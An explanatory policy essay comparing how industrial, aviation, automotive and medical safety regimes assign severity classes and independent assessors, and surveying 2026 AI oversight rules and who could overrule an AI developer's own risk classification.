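IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. During design and construction, the SIL determines who may assess the work. At earlier stages, including the hazard analysis, the consequence of an accident determines this instead. The two scales are separate but follow the same pattern.

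| Consequence (used for the hazard analysis) | SIL (used for design and construction) | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Another person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Another person, or another department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | 3 | Another department, or another organisation if the design is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Another organisation |

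Even "another organisation" can be part of the same company, as long as it has separate management and resources.

The first column is circular because the estimate of the consequence comes from the analysis that the assessor has to check. Suppose the team behind the ambulance dispatch agent writes "minor injury" when it should have written "several deaths". A colleague under the same manager may then assess the hazard analysis, and that colleague is less likely to object than someone under a different manager.

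Aviation software also needs more independent checking when its failure would be more severe. DO-178C requires someone independent to check 30 of the 71 objectives at level A (the most severe), 18 at level B, five at level C and two at level D.

ISO 26262, the car standard, avoids part of the problem by treating the hazard analysis differently from the later assessment of the whole system.

| What someone reviews | QM | A | B | C | D |
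|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis, including the levels it assigns | Another department | Another department | Another department | Another department | Another department |
| The functional safety of the finished system | No requirement | No requirement | Recommended, by another person | Another team | Another department |

A carmaker that rates a steering fault B instead of D avoids the compulsory assessment in the second row, but someone from another department or an outside organisation must already have checked the B. That person may still work for the carmaker and want the car to ship on time. Even so, the order of the checks is sound, and AI developers could copy it. Every class gets the same independent review first, and the class then determines how much more checking follows.

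### Developer, outsider or regulator

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, then published the result. Developers make most severity judgements about AI this way, and there are some good reasons for them to do so. They have the logs, the unpublished tests and the list of systems their agents can reach. They can act quickly, which matters when a new model arrives every few months. They can also keep dangerous details private. This is important because a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would be useful to anyone trying to build one.

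People outside a company can challenge a published class only to the extent that the company also publishes its reasoning. If OpenAI had classed Astra as High, few outsiders would have had the evidence to dispute it.

For airliners, the manufacturer proposes a class for each failure condition, and the authority has to accept the safety assessment before it certifies the aircraft. This uses the manufacturer's knowledge and gives the authority a veto. The veto does little good if the authority doesn't understand the system or leaves the checking to the manufacturer's own staff, as happened to some extent with the 737 MAX. In response, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, which bars the FAA from delegating its review of critical systems until the agency has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The "major"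 classification for MCAS had rested on that kind of assumption.

Getting outside agreement is also slow. The MAX took about five years to go from application to certificate, and an AI developer would replace its model many times in that period.

The regulator sets the class of a medical device by rule. The US Food and Drug Administration has classified about 1,700 types of device, from class I (the lowest risk) to class III. The maker of a familiar type looks up the class rather than negotiating it. A new type starts in class III by law, and its maker has to persuade the agency to lower it. That default is worth copying because it avoids what happened with the Nimrod aircraft, which kept flying with unclassified hazards.

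Rules can also be wrong for a long time. Surgical mesh was in class II in 2008, when the agency warned of complications from placing it through the vagina to repair prolapsed organs. In 2011 the agency said serious complications were not rare, but it didn't move that use to class III until 2016. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for that use.

A rule also works only if its writers anticipated the use. The EU's AI Act lists systems intended for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, although the resulting duties do not apply yet. A model that sends out ambulances would be on the list whatever its developer thought. The coding agent that edits settings in the dispatch software could stop every ambulance in the region by mistake, but it might not be on the list because nobody intended it to dispatch anything.

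The EU's rules for medical devices combine all three arrangements. The manufacturer applies published classification rules, a private "notified body" checks the result, and a national authority settles any dispute between them. But most devices in class I, the lowest class, need no notified body, so a manufacturer that puts its product in that class usually avoids the check.

Slow outside review may matter less for AI than developers suggest, because the severity of a failure usually changes more slowly than its likelihood. If an agent shuts down an emergency dispatch service, about as many people die whichever version of the model it runs on. An outsider could take three months to agree that the class is "catastrophic", and the developer could then update the failure rates with each new model. The outsider would need to review the class again if the agent gained access to more systems, or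 if a new model could cause a kind of harm that earlier ones couldn't. If the two disagreed, the higher class would apply until they resolved the dispute. This would give the developer a reason to resolve it quickly, whereas under most current arrangements it can wait.

### What AI rules and promises allow

An outside reviewer can correct a severity class only if they have access to the hazard analysis and some way to make their objections affect the classification. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

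| Rule or promise | Does the reviewer see the hazard analysis? | May the reviewer reject a class? | May the reviewer publish a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, external evaluators | Not necessarily, as their job is to test the model | No | Yes, within confidentiality terms |
| Illinois SB 315, annual auditor | Yes, where the audit reasonably requires it | No | Only through a report that the developer publishes and may redact |
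| California SB 813, verification organisation | Only if the developer hires it and grants access | No | The law gives it no such right |
| California AB 1405, registered auditor | Depends on the audit, but the report must state any material gap in access | No | The law gives it no such right, and the report goes to the developer |
| White House accord, external auditor | Not specified | No such power | Not specified |
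| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably, as they would work inside the company | No announced power | Not settled in public |
| Planned industry standards body | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. A developer may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators control the publication of their findings. METR had less control over its 2026 reviews, which Anthropic could veto. However, the developer sets its own risk tiers under the Code.

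The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position than the evaluators. Signatories have to send it their framework and a report on each model, so it sees the reasoning behind a tier. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw it. Of the rules now in force, this comes closest to giving an outsider the last word, though the Office does not approve the developer's tier in advance.

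According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers. Illinois will require them from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material the audit reasonably needs. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive files on its premises without taking notes. These access rules weaken the argument that secrecy rules out a proper review.

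The weak point is that the auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which requires the developer to define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. If a framework rates a pathway to a mass-casualty cyberattack as moderate, and staff follow the framework exactly, the auditor could think the rating absurd and still have to report compliance.

The one way around this is the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knowingly published too low a class might break that rule, though an honest mistake like Boeing's assumption about pilots probably wouldn't.

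The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, so readers may at least learn that something is missing. The act bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the auditor has another reason to be tactful, because the developer chooses whom to hire the following year.

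California passed two laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Assessing risks is closer to judging severity than auditing compliance is. But no developer has to hire one of these organizations, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may have some incentive to take part, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a developer's AI can treat an audit done to an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

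From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to audit the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These auditors may not audit their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking a job there during the audit.

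AB 1405's most useful clause for checking severity requires the auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence or access. If a developer withheld a relevant hazard log, the auditor would have to say so in the report. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require the developer to publish it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), and commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing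 method.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on outside auditors, who assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Under this wording, the auditors take the developer's intentions as given. If a company classed a failure as minor and therefore never meant to monitor it, the monitoring would still be operating as intended even though it didn't cover that failure.

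In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who attend meetings and read internal messages could learn how staff chose a severity class, including which higher classes they considered and rejected. They might also grow friendly with the people they evaluate, as resident inspectors in any industry can. The most important question is whether evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission, which neither company appears to have settled publicly.

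OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set AI standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's reported name and says it is modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

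The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA. A body without that government backing could still improve matters by publishing a common severity scale, but a member that disliked the class it was given might leave.

Live Science's opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* offers a more hopeful precedent. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because one company's failure had damaged them all. The institute keeps its plant ratings confidential, but a bad rating raises what an operator pays for insurance. The institute works alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant.

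### Who could overrule a developer?

The US government has already overruled one developer. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune). In August the White House declined to publish the model evaluation framework it was discussing with developers. Officials can therefore have the last word in practice, but developers can't look up what would trigger an intervention, and outside reviewers can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

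Anthropic has proposed a more formal process in a draft federal law, described in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Independent evaluators, overseen by the Commerce Department, would determine whether a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a federal judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt it. The developer would no longer have the final say on severity, at least for the worst cases. But the process would start only once a risk was imminent, which is late to correct a class that should have shaped the design. The developers might also pay the evaluators' salaries.

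Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and government authority to block training or releases. It also notes that the voluntary promises of September had produced no new laws by early December. Also in November, ten AI companies and six governments backed a declaration in Paris under which the companies will permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce it, and Google, Meta, the US and China have not signed.

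David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and that keep smaller rivals out. His objection has some force for companies that adapt small models for their own use, but much less for the developers covered by the Illinois law. If a person-month costs $50,000, the four that reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case would cost $200,000, or 0.04% of the revenue at which the Illinois duties begin. An audit with full access would cost more, but even ten times as much would be less than 0.5% of the smallest covered company's revenue.
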